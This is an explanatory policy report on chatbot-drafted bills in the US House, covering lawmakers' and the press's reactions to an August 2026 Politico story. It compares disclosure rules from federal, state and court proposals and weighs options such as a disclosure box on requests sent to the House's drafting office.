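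A public inventory, even a complete one, might show that an office uses Claude to draft legislation, but it would not disclose which bills or passages Claude wrote.

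## How lawmakers and commentators reacted

Several news outlets picked up Politico's story within days, but lawmakers said little. Most critics objected to the errors in AI-drafted bills and the work of fixing them. Few focused on staff not disclosing where the text came from.

The most widely repeated comments appeared in Politico's story of August 17, 2026, rather than in response to it. The story quoted Norma Torres and Joe Morelle, two House Democrats on the Committee on House Administration; Wade Ballou, the former head of the drafting office; and four outside specialists in legislative technology, Daniel Schuman, Charlotte Lee, Marci Harris and Ari Hershowitz. Warren Burke, the office's current head, declined to comment, according to The Next Web.

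Few lawmakers, if any, seem to have commented publicly on the story between then and December. The House is usually away from Washington in late August, and members had midterm elections to fight in November. They may also have wanted to avoid questions about their own offices. Three weeks before the story, the House's modernization subcommittee was promoting new technology, including funding for PRISM, a system to improve how the Rules Committee receives amendments, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Legislative Data Update* (2026).

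### Whether the sponsor's responsibility is enough

Torres told Politico that members and their staff are responsible for the bills they introduce, a duty that "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". On this view, sponsors should answer for the whole of a bill because they chose to introduce it, and it matters little whether an aide, a lobbyist or Claude wrote the first draft. Sponsors have long introduced other people's text on the same terms. The principle is also practical, because nobody has to work out whether a bill contains AI-drafted text to know who is responsible for it.

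Morelle put more weight on the risks. Charles quotes him as warning that AI could introduce errors and unintended legal consequences, or produce "language that does not accurately reflect a member's policy intent". That last risk complicates Torres's principle, because sponsors can't properly defend choices they don't know about, such as a chatbot-generated penalty in the grain-elevator bill.

Morelle also said that AI cannot replace the professionals in the drafting office. This is a better argument for full legal review than for banning chatbots, and it is consistent with 2025, when he asked about printing unreviewed bills on colored paper.

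Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs the consultancy Good Tech Advisory, had raised a broader objection in an interview with McQue before Politico's story. Firth-Butterfield said that society was "leaping ahead into a world where AI creates our laws" without having agreed to it, and that the public had no way to question how and why lawmakers used the tools. Firth-Butterfield also argued that no one can hold an AI system to account, because it can't explain why it chose particular words.

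Torres could reply that voters can hold the sponsor to account instead. That works reasonably well if a bill passes and does visible harm. But most bills never get that far, and a voter who dislikes a clause can't tell whether the member wanted it or overlooked it.

Sponsors might also miss a slant in the text. The Washington Post pointed out on August 13 that a member can fire a speechwriter, while chatbots come from companies that Congress is supposed to regulate. Vermont state representative Monique Priestley worried that an AI company could adjust a model's output to suit its own policy interests. She had asked a model about the harms of AI and was surprised when it gave her evidence that AI was risky. This is mildly reassuring, but a few questions like that would not reveal a subtle bias, such as one in how a model defines "developer" in a bill on AI liability.

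Decker studied political slant but did not look for wording that favored AI companies. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, voiced the general worry when he told the Post, "We want to make sure we're using AI, and AI isn't using us."

### Whether AI can draft law

Schuman runs the American Governance Institute, a nonprofit that works on government technology. He told Politico that AI is useful for many things but "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". His group plans to use AI to match videos with the hearings they show, according to *Leveling Up Congressional Modernization* in its newsletter, First Branch Forecast. Anyone can catch a wrong match by watching a minute of video, but a mistake in a bill may go unnoticed until somebody applies for a grant or goes to court.

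Ballou told Politico that AI can help lawmakers process information but cannot replace the art of drafting. Few people have seen more House bills than he has, but he left the office in 2024, before the models that staff now use came out. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly told McQue that language models cannot supply the policy judgment that makes a law effective and fair.

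The law professor Ryan Calo described a different problem to McQue. Because models learn from existing laws, drafting with them may save time but lead to "conformity to what we've done in the past". This could matter a lot to a member who wants to try something new, since the chatbot may produce the usual kind of grant program and the draft will look normal, though it would hardly affect a bill that extends an existing program by five years.

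Some of these criticisms apply to how people use AI as well as to AI itself. An aide who types a one-line request will probably get a bill full of unexamined choices, but could instead tell the chatbot to ask about territories, penalties and tax treatment before drafting. The published accounts of Politico's story don't identify which models or instructions produced the faulty drafts. Models have also improved quickly, so those drafts may not reflect what the best current models can do.

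Schuman also judges chatbot drafts by a high standard, whether they are ready to become law. Few first drafts by people meet it, which is one reason the House employs drafting lawyers. Even if he is right that nobody should enact a chatbot's bill as it stands, a chatbot could still be a sensible way to start one if the lawyers can fix its draft faster than they could write a new one.

Coglianese suggested testing part of this by giving trained people and language models the same draft legislation, asking both to find the errors, and comparing the results. This would measure how well AI reviews bills rather than how well it writes them, but it would still be useful to the House, because a model that reliably caught bad citations could check drafts before they reached the lawyers.

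### Unequal access to AI

Lee, who works for the software company Granicus, told Politico there was "a complete incongruency" in letting members and interest groups write with AI while the drafting lawyers cannot use commercial AI tools. A chatbot can write a ten-page bill in a minute or two, but a lawyer still has to read it. The Next Web compares this with another case from August, in which somebody reported 55 software vulnerabilities within days, 54 of which AI had invented.

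Hershowitz expected the drafting office's volume problem to get much worse, telling Politico that it was "already at 10" and that people should now multiply it by 100. Requests to the office rose only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months of the current Congress. Hershowitz may have meant the amount of text in each request, which the office does not publish, or future growth.

The House cannot stop lobbyists from using ChatGPT, but it could reduce the imbalance by giving its drafting lawyers better tools. AI would speed up only some of their work. It might find a wrong section number in seconds, but a lawyer would still have to ask the sponsor whether a program should cover tribal nations. Simpler software could also help. First Branch Forecast describes a proposal from the Clerk and the drafting office for a portal where members' offices could track their requests, which would reduce emails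 to the lawyers.

Harris, of the POPVOX Foundation, told Politico that any discussion of Congress's ability to legislate is a discussion of the drafting office. That is a good reason to protect the lawyers' time, but it doesn't settle whether the House should discourage AI drafts or invest in handling them. The foundation supports wider use of AI with training and guardrails, as Aubrey Wilson, its managing director, argued in the interview with Tews.

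People familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress had adopted AI quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch. One said that otherwise "we're not performing effective oversight". According to McQue, the Trump administration was planning to use Google's Gemini to draft transportation regulations. If agencies write rules faster, congressional staff will have more to read. That is a stronger argument for using AI to analyze regulations than for using it to write bills, since the House already produces far more bills than it can pass.

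### Lost expertise

TaxProf Blog responded to Politico on August 22 with a longer history, citing research by the legal scholar George Yin on "structural" tax legislation, meaning technical bills that keep the tax system working. Yin found that committee staffs grew in the 1970s and shrank after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, especially at the Ways and Means Committee. Partisan aides made up a growing share of the staff involved in tax bills after 1990. The nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation did less work shaping bills and more estimating the revenue they would raise.

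The decline goes beyond tax. Noveck (2025) testified at a House hearing that December that committee staffs were roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies had shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

The drafting office only partly fits this pattern. By Burke's figures, it has 59 percent more attorneys than in the 116th Congress (2019–2020), but their average experience has fallen by 22 percent. The long decline is clearer in the committees, which used to have more people who could answer the attorneys' questions.

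Commentators on both left and right have complained that Congress lacks technical expertise. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, published on September 18 in the liberal magazine The American Prospect, Moran (2026) blames Republicans for closing the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The office had advised Congress on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraphs. Moran argues that lawmakers now have few trustworthy sources on technology, while six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress.

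Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that there was "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". Moran and Hammond were discussing how well Congress understands technology, so their arguments apply only indirectly to AI-drafted bills. A revived technology office could explain what chatbots tend to get wrong. It would not tell a member whether help with dust-control equipment should be a credit or a grant, though more experienced committee staff might.

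Hiring staff would not end AI drafting, because even new hires might use ChatGPT to save an afternoon's work. But it would make someone more likely to notice a bad clause before the bill reached the drafting office.

TaxProf Blog also casts some doubt on the idea that Congress once settled policy before anyone wrote a bill. Around the Second World War, expert drafters such as Middleton Beaman and Stanley Surrey were already writing tax bills as short, targeted amendments that only specialists could follow. But they also wrote committee reports alongside the text, and members used those reports to make decisions about it. A chatbot can write a report too, but without an expert to check both documents, the report may repeat the bill's mistakes in plainer English.

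### AI drafts with human checks

Most supporters of AI drafting spoke before Politico's story. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used ChatGPT to write a resolution supporting Congress's attention to AI. Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI. The experiment was safe because a resolution of that kind expresses an opinion and does not change the law.

Priestley described more substantial use of AI to McQue. She asks a chatbot to review particular provisions of draft bills and suggest changes. While using AI to study how other states protect the data they hold, she came across California's State Information Practices Act. She then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on the issue, and introduced a Vermont bill based on the California law. She has another person look at what she produces.

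Priestley used the chatbot for research and then checked with people, which is close to TaxProf Blog's suggestion to use AI repeatedly within a conversation between policy staff and drafters. She seems to have learned more by working this way, so her approach may also answer the concern, relayed by Engadget, that staff who draft with AI learn less about the issue.

Coglianese compared AI drafting help to a spell checker, and Calo told McQue that AI was neither a substitute for due diligence nor "cause for panic". Senator Elissa Slotkin, whose office allows AI with limits, told the Post she had not banned it because she expected young staff to find "new and interesting ways of doing this" whatever the office's policy, and she did not want to ignore that. A ban might make staff hide their AI use, and an aide who has broken an office rule is less likely to tell a drafting lawyer about it.

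The case for using AI with human checks depends on people doing the checks. Coglianese warned that the speed and polish of a model's answers can make policymakers too trusting, and that the answers often convey too little uncertainty. Priestley noted that chatbot answers tend to support the user's opinions, which is a particular problem for a legislator trying to build a case for a bill. She did not know how many colleagues were "just blindly asking ChatGPT for things".

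Who should do the checking is also disputed. Calo expects senior staff and then members to vet early drafts. The people Politico interviewed described drafts that reached the drafting office full of mistakes, so the earlier checks on those drafts had either failed or never happened. An office that uses AI to save its own time and leaves the checking to the House's lawyers follows Calo's advice about saving time but not about vetting.

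### What the press stressed

Jeff Charles wrote about the Politico story for the conservative site Townhall. The left-leaning site Raw Story published *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026) the same day. Both articles rely heavily on Politico's reporting and reach much the same conclusion.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Main concern | What it added or emphasized |
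|---|---|---|---|
| Townhall (Charles) | August 17 | Errors and overworked lawyers | The Republican "Byrd Bot" and AI use by both parties |
| Raw Story | August 17 | Errors | The Claude label in Luna's summary |
| Engadget | August 18 | Errors | Staff who know less about their own bills |
| Gizmodo | August | More work for the people who read bills | A comparison with AI-written lawsuits |
| The Next Web | August | Workload | What the evidence had not established |
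| TaxProf Blog | August 22 | Lost expertise | The history of tax drafting |

Neither partisan outlet used the story only to attack the other party. Raw Story used a Republican as its example but mainly criticized Congress as a whole. Charles discussed a Republican tool, said both parties had used AI to create legislation, and quoted Morelle, a Democrat, on the dangers.

Gizmodo's comparison with lawsuits is apt because in both cases AI gives more people the confidence to write documents in precise legal language, which somebody else then has to read. But a judge can penalize a lawyer for citing an invented case in a public filing, while the drafting office can only correct the bill, and its duty of confidentiality keeps the mistake private.

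Engadget made the office's response sound more recent than it was. Its article describes the Comparative Print Suite, which dates from 2022, as a tool that a working group developed to cope with AI-drafted bills.

None of these outlets treated non-disclosure as the main fault. The Next Web came closest, in a short passage of an article about workload. It reported the staffer's remark that using AI still feels taboo and called disclosure "patchy by nature". It compared the situation with the European Union's AI Act, and said that under the Act a proofread email may need a label when an AI-written article does not. Raw Story opened by describing AI as having "quietly wormed its way" into the drafting of laws, then moved on to the errors.

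Secrecy had received more attention before Politico's story. McQue wrote that lawmakers and companies were "quietly using AI to draft legislation" and included Firth-Butterfield's argument that the public could not question it. The Post's investigation focused on the lack of oversight. The later focus on errors probably arose largely because many of Politico's sources had worked with the drafting office. Bad drafts make extra work for the office's lawyers whether or not aides admit to using Claude, but the lawyers may never have a reason to ask whether AI was used in a good draft.

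## Whether disclosure has been proposed, and how a rule could work

Nobody appears to have proposed that Congress require disclosure of AI-drafted bill text. Searches of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no such bill, resolution, House rule or committee recommendation, though they could have missed a minor resolution that no reporter covered. The House's 2024 guardrail calls for "considerations" about disclosure but does not require it. Representatives Torres and Morelle commented on Politico's story, but the statements The Next Web quotes do not propose a rule.

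Lawmakers have proposed disclosure rules for federal agencies, speeches in the New York legislature and lawyers' court filings. The House could adapt parts of these proposals for its own bills.

### Proposals for the January 2027 rules

The House adopts its rules at the start of each Congress, so the next natural opportunity to add a disclosure rule is January 2027. The House Committee on Rules held its *Member Day Hearing on Proposed Rules Changes for the 120th Congress* (2026) on September 2, about two weeks after Politico's story. According to NOTUS's *‘This Place Doesn’t Have to Work This Way’*, about a dozen lawmakers offered ideas. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed mandatory training on classified information. Another member may have raised AI disclosure, but the news searches found no sign of it.

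Outside groups have not asked for disclosure either. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges House to Adopt Institutional Reforms in the 120th Congress* (2026), a letter, groups from across the political spectrum ask for more staff capacity, more chances to legislate, stronger ethics rules and a select committee on House reform. BPC Action's *Improving Government Operability and Fiscal Responsibility* contains eight recommendations, none about AI. One would let a Democrat and a Republican sponsor a bill jointly, partly for transparency, but it does not address who writes the bill.

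The majority could still add a disclosure rule before the House votes. The January 2025 rules package already has a provision on bringing AI into House operations (Hudiburg, 2025). The new House could extend that provision by telling House officers to design a disclosure form.

### The REAL Act

The closest federal proposal is the Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act, or REAL Act (H.R. 6571), which Representatives Bill Foster (D-IL) and Pete Sessions (R-TX) introduced on December 10, 2025. It would require federal officials to label content that generative AI created or changed, but it would not apply to members of Congress, their staff or their bills.

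The U.S. House of Representatives' *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025) defines a "Federal official" as the president, the vice president, or any officer or employee of an agency. "Agency" means the Executive Office of the President or any agency as defined in section 551 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which excludes Congress. Therefore, neither an aide who drafts a bill with ChatGPT nor a lawyer in the drafting office is a federal official under the act.

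The act does not define a publication. It forbids officials to "publish, disseminate, or otherwise release" AI content without a disclaimer, which must explain in plain language that generative AI was involved, how, and what technology the official used. There are five exceptions:

- communications not intended for public release
- classified content, if the agency keeps a summary or description that complies with the act
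- minor visual changes, such as cropping a photo
- routine drafts and other text documents, if the AI tool was for efficiency and agency staff reviewed the document before publication
- personal posts that have nothing to do with official duties

FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill asks agencies to label AI-generated content* describes the exception for staff review as if it covered all AI-generated content. The bill limits the exception to text, so an agency would still have to label an AI-generated image that its staff had checked.

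Agencies help write many bills, but the act would rarely require them to disclose AI use in those either. Suppose the Department of Agriculture drafts the grain-elevator bill with Copilot and emails it to a House aide. The department does not intend the email for public release, so the first exception applies. If it later posts the proposal on its website, it can rely on the text exception as long as an employee has reviewed the document.

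Adding Congress to the definition of an agency would change little, because nearly every sponsor could claim that someone in the office had reviewed the bill. The exception for reviewed material suits the act's purpose, which Foster described as making sure that official information is "legitimate and based in reality". Checking a press release for false statements serves that purpose. But an aide could check the elevator bill for mistakes and still not notice that nobody had chosen its $5,000 penalty.

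### Legislators who disclosed without a rule

Representative Ted Lieu voluntarily disclosed that ChatGPT had written H.Res. 66, the resolution he introduced in January 2023. The prompt is also public. According to Akin's *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023), ChatGPT was told that it was Lieu and asked for a resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". Publishing the prompt is more useful than just labeling the resolution as AI-written, because readers can see that the prompt contains almost no policy and that the chatbot therefore supplied nearly all the details.

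State legislators have disclosed AI use in other ways. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold began a bill's title with "An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT", according to LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers’ Attention to AI*. New York Assembly member Clyde Vanel disclosed in 2023 that AI had helped research and draft a bill on tenants' access to rental agreements, according to NPR. Alexander Kolodin told KJZZ that ChatGPT had written the definition of a deepfake in his Arizona bill and that several lawyers had reviewed the language (*An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI*, 2024).

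Three of these four measures were about AI, so using a chatbot helped make the sponsor's point. A House member would gain much less from announcing that Claude wrote a routine amendment to a spending bill. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to cover the experiments but not the everyday use that Politico described.

South Dakota is a partial exception. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes state legislators who volunteered their AI use in committee. John Hughes told the House Taxation Committee that a colleague, Kent Roe, had helped him use Grok to fit a bill into the state's property tax system. Scott Odenbach said he had used "a little AI", "but maybe not enough". Their openness contrasts with the US House, where a staffer called AI use taboo.

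Odenbach has also asked Grok for first drafts of bills, but he told Hult he couldn't remember which ones. Even a legislator who is willing to disclose AI use may therefore be unable to unless someone records it at the time.

### Rules for legislatures

New York's CANDOR Act comes closest to a mandatory disclosure rule for legislators, but it covers speeches, not bills. The Assembly version was introduced on September 2 at the request of Assemblymember Pirozzolo and is listed as in committee (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A11684*, 2026). Senator Chan introduced a Senate version a week later. Fanning (2026), in *Did AI write that speech?*, reported that "countless" New York lawmakers were using AI to draft floor speeches.

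The New York State Senate's *compulsory artificial narrative disclosure for official rhetoric (CANDOR) act* (2026) would require members whose remarks AI drafted "in whole or in part" to say so before speaking. They would have to state the approximate percentage of AI text and declare that the words are "not the product of my own organic intellect". Members who did not comply would face a point of order (a formal objection that someone has broken the rules), and the official record would permanently carry a warning of a "High Probability of Automated Plagiarism".

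The act does not explain how to calculate the percentage or establish that a member broke the rule. A member also seems unlikely to read that statement aloud willingly. Legislators who use AI would have a strong reason to deny it, and the official record could label someone who wrote every word a probable plagiarist.

In California, Assemblymember Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026. NPR reported that it would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it, but Krell did not explain how anyone would determine that. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then the voters' approval. It would not require disclosure and might discourage it, because a sponsor who admitted using ChatGPT would give opponents evidence for striking down the law.

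Few other legislatures have rules on AI use. KMUW (2026), a Kansas public radio station, interviewed Uddin, the state legislature's technology chief, who opposes using AI to draft bill text because adding or dropping a "not" can change a bill's meaning. South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, which reviews every bill before introduction, has no formal AI policy. The newsletter State of the Art cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey in which AI use among legislative staff rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025. The number of legislatures with formal AI policies stayed flat.

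National parliaments have mostly relied on advice. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of parliaments, published voluntary guidelines in 2024 that include transparency as a principle. Such principles can help a parliament write its own rule, but they don't entitle a drafting lawyer to know whether AI was used. Suvanto and colleagues measured a rise in undisclosed AI use in the British and Swedish parliaments, which suggests that many members don't disclose their use voluntarily.

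### Rules for courts

Courts have more experience with mandatory disclosure. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate that year but decided not to adopt it in 2024.

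State legislators have considered requiring disclosure of AI use in legal work. California's legislature sent SB 574 to the governor in late August 2026. According to California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026), it would require lawyers to disclose generative AI use in court documents, ensure that the material is accurate and keep clients' private information out of nonconfidential tools. BillTrack50's *NY A09097* (2025) describes a New York bill, still in committee in January 2026, that would require disclosure to the court, clients and criminal defendants.

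Compliance with such rules is hard to measure. Judges catch some lawyers whose chatbots invented a case, because somebody looks up the citation. But a lawyer who corrected the AI's mistakes and signed a false certificate would probably escape notice, so the known errors don't show what share of lawyers disclose honestly.

Another approach is to prohibit certain errors, whether or not AI caused them. A New York bill from Senator Michelle Hinchey, S.10741, would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their opinions, as Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reported. The House could similarly refuse to accept bills that amend nonexistent sections of law. Its Comparative Print Suite can already detect some of these mistakes, and nobody would have to prove who made them. But such a rule wouldn't stop a bill whose definition accidentally leaves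 out the territories, because that definition would still be legally valid.

### How much AI use should count

A House rule would first have to define the AI use it covers. Percentages, as in the CANDOR Act, are a poor choice for bills. Suppose the grain-elevator bill is 2,000 words long and Claude wrote only a 20-word definition of "State". That 1 percent of the text could decide whether Puerto Rico gets any money. Or suppose ChatGPT wrote all 2,000 words and a drafting lawyer replaced 1,900 of them. The AI share would fall from 100 percent when the draft arrived to 5 percent at introduction, and either could be the correct figure to disclose.

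A rule that counted only first drafts would also miss bills revised with AI. Roe told Hult that he runs all his bill drafts through Grok but has never used it to write one from scratch. If Grok rewrites a tax exemption so that it covers different properties, the sponsor has as much reason to check it as if Grok had written the whole exemption.

A better test would be whether AI wrote a provision or changed its meaning. It would exclude spelling corrections and a request to find the right section number, but include a new penalty or a rewritten definition. Some cases would still be borderline, such as when an aide asks Copilot to "simplify" a paragraph and doesn't notice that it removed an exception. Ryan Calo told NPR that rules against AI in lawmaking need "a level of precision" about what they prohibit and for whom. Disclosure rules need precision too, but mistakes would do less harm because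 an aide who was unsure could disclose.

### Who certifies and who learns

The aide who sends text to the drafting office is the most practical person to certify how it was written, because the member may never have seen the draft. The POPVOX Foundation's *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* already includes an acknowledgement agreement on the office's general rules, so a certificate for each bill would be a small addition. If the statement is public, however, the member should sign it, because the member introduces the bill and answers to voters.

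Neither can certify what they don't know. A form for the drafting office could deal with this by allowing an honest "don't know" and asking where the text came from. For example:

> Did generative AI write any provision in this text, or change what a provision means? Yes / No / Don't know
>
> If yes, which provisions?
>
> Who supplied the text, and did you ask them about AI?

The last question would make it harder for an aide to stay ignorant on purpose. It would also give the lawyer someone to contact, through the aide, about a strange definition.

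Who can read a disclosure depends on where the House keeps it. The drafting office has to keep a disclosure form confidential, though it could publish totals. A public statement could accompany the constitutional authority statement that a sponsor already attaches to every bill. For amendments, the Rules Committee could add a question to its submission form and post the answer beside the summary. An entry in a lobbying report would also be public, but it would be separate from the bill, so a reader would have to know to look for it.

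### What happens on a breach

Most of the proposed penalties would work badly for bills. If a missing disclosure led to a point of order, as in New York, opponents could hold up a bill by disputing who wrote one of its sections. Invalidating the law, as Krell proposes, would be worse. A grain elevator that had already spent its grant could lose its legal right to the money years later because an aide had used Claude without disclosing it.

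The REAL Act's approach to correction is more promising. An agency that failed to label AI content would have to retract it as far as possible, explain the failure and, where appropriate, issue a corrected version. In the House, a sponsor who found a mistake in a disclosure statement could file a corrected one without affecting the bill, while deliberate lies could go to the Ethics Committee. A member or aide who made an honest mistake on the form would then have little reason to hide it.

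### Three designs applied

The table compares three possible rules: a box on the request to the drafting office, a public statement from the sponsor at introduction, and a new line in lobbying reports. The first column of results covers the Luna amendment, assuming, as Luna said, that its text did not come from Claude. The second covers the grain-elevator bill, which a trade association's policy director wrote with Claude without telling the lobbyist.

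| Rule | Luna amendment | Grain-elevator bill |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the drafting request | "No" | "Don't know", unless the aide asks and the association answers |
| Sponsor's public statement | Does not apply, unless the rule covers amendments; then "no" | "Not to my knowledge" |
| Line in lobbying reports | Nothing, unless a lobbyist supplied the text | "Yes", if the lobbying firm asks its client |

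None of the three would have required disclosure of the one well-known use of AI, Claude's summary of the Luna amendment, because they cover only legal text. There is a case for covering summaries too, because some members may read nothing else before a vote. But a rule that covered every document about a bill would also apply to press releases and talking points, which would make the few disclosures about legal text harder to find.

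The rules would be more useful if Claude had in fact written the amendment's first draft. With a "yes" on the drafting request, the lawyer would have known to check for choices that no person had made. That answer would not have settled the public argument, because the office could not reveal it. A public statement could have settled it, because Luna would have had to give a formal answer instead of a series of social media posts.

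In the elevator case, the first two rules fail because the person who knows Claude was used never has to sign anything. The lobbying report would cover earlier stages of drafting, but only if Congress amended the Lobbying Disclosure Act and required firms to ask their clients. The report could also arrive months after the lawyer had finished the bill, and a small group below the lobbying thresholds would not have to file one.

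A simpler fix is to attach the policy director's answer to the draft. The association would fill in a short statement when it sent the text to the lobbyist, and the lobbyist and the aide would pass it on. A volunteer group could complete the statement as easily as Citigroup could. The House cannot easily punish an association that lies, but offices could refuse drafts that arrive without a statement.

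On present evidence, an AI disclosure box on the drafting request is the best place to start. The House could introduce it without a new law, and confidentiality would make it less risky for aides to answer honestly. The box would do little for bills sent only for formatting. The office could require legal review whenever an aide ticks "yes", but an aide in a hurry would then have reason to tick "no". Requiring some review of every bill, as South Dakota does, would avoid that problem but give the lawyers more work.

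### The case for disclosure

Disclosure would help the drafting lawyers spot details that nobody deliberately chose, such as the elevator bill's two-year deadline. But careful review should catch many problems without it, and Burke says outside text is slow to review no matter who wrote it. That is a good reason to ask for the source of all outside text, including whether AI was used.

The argument from public accountability is weaker if disclosure consists only of a label. Voters can already hold the sponsor responsible, and they can't judge a bill's quality from the words "drafted with AI". In a Stanford experiment with 1,500 Americans, labels on AI-generated policy messages changed people's beliefs about who wrote them, but the researchers found no evidence of a significant change in the messages' persuasiveness, FedScoop reported. It would be more useful for sponsors to publish the prompt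 behind a bill, such as Lieu's, because voters could compare what the office asked for with what the chatbot added, though some members will object that this reveals their strategy.

A rule would also produce evidence about how common AI drafting is. If aides ticked "yes" on 600 of 12,000 requests, the reported share would be 5 percent. If only half of those who should have ticked "yes" did so, the real share would be 10 percent. Nobody would know how many aides answered honestly, so the count would be closer to a minimum than an estimate, and a rise over time could mean more AI use or more honest answers. Surveys have the same weakness. According to State of the Art, Will Clark of the National Conference of State Legislatures said the 44 percent figure came from people "willing to admit that they're using this".

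Even an incomplete count would be useful for research. The drafting office would know which requests to time if it wanted to test the claim that repairing an AI draft takes longer than starting afresh. With the sponsors' permission, researchers could also use the disclosed drafts to measure how often AI detectors miss AI-written bill text.

### The case against it

Requiring disclosure only for AI may seem odd, since human ghostwriters also go unnamed. Congress did not require the House bill that closely followed Citigroup's text to name the bank, and the public had more reason to care about Citigroup's role than it would about Claude's. This objection is largely right, but it is a better argument for a broader rule on who supplied a bill's text than for having no rule. Chatbot text can also be harder for the drafting lawyer to work with, because the aide who copied a clause may be unable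 to explain what it is for, as a lobbyist who wrote it usually could.

A second difficulty is that AI is becoming part of ordinary software. According to Hult, most legal research tools now include it, among them the ones South Dakota's drafting lawyers use. The CANDOR Act's definition of AI is so broad that it might cover predictive text in email. If a House rule used a similar definition, nearly every aide would have to tick "yes" and the answers would be useless. Asking whether AI changed what a provision means would avoid much of this problem, because the answer would depend on the result rather than the software. But aides would have to notice such changes to report them, and the least careful readers would miss the most.

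Labels could also hurt careful users. An aide who spends a day checking Claude's draft and then discloses its use may attract more suspicion than one who pastes in an answer and says nothing. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, drew a public backlash in October after openly citing Gemini in support of a policy, and Cary Coglianese told NPR that many people feel "somewhat of an ick factor" about laws created by something nonhuman. The Stanford result is somewhat reassuring, but the study tested whether readers found a message persuasive, not whether they thought less of the politician behind it. A confidential box avoids most of the stigma, and a public statement could reduce it by letting sponsors say who checked the text, as Kolodin did.

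Finally, false denials are hard to prove. AI detectors are too unreliable on bill text to justify a penalty, and an aide who used a free account may leave no trace in House records. Offices could keep prompts and early drafts for a few months to help honest staff remember what they did, but an aide who wanted to hide AI use could avoid saving them.

No known House rule requires aides to disclose that they used AI to draft a bill, so much of the current nondisclosure may not involve lying. A direct question on a form would probably get a truthful answer from many people who would not have volunteered the information, even if the House could rarely catch those who answered falsely.
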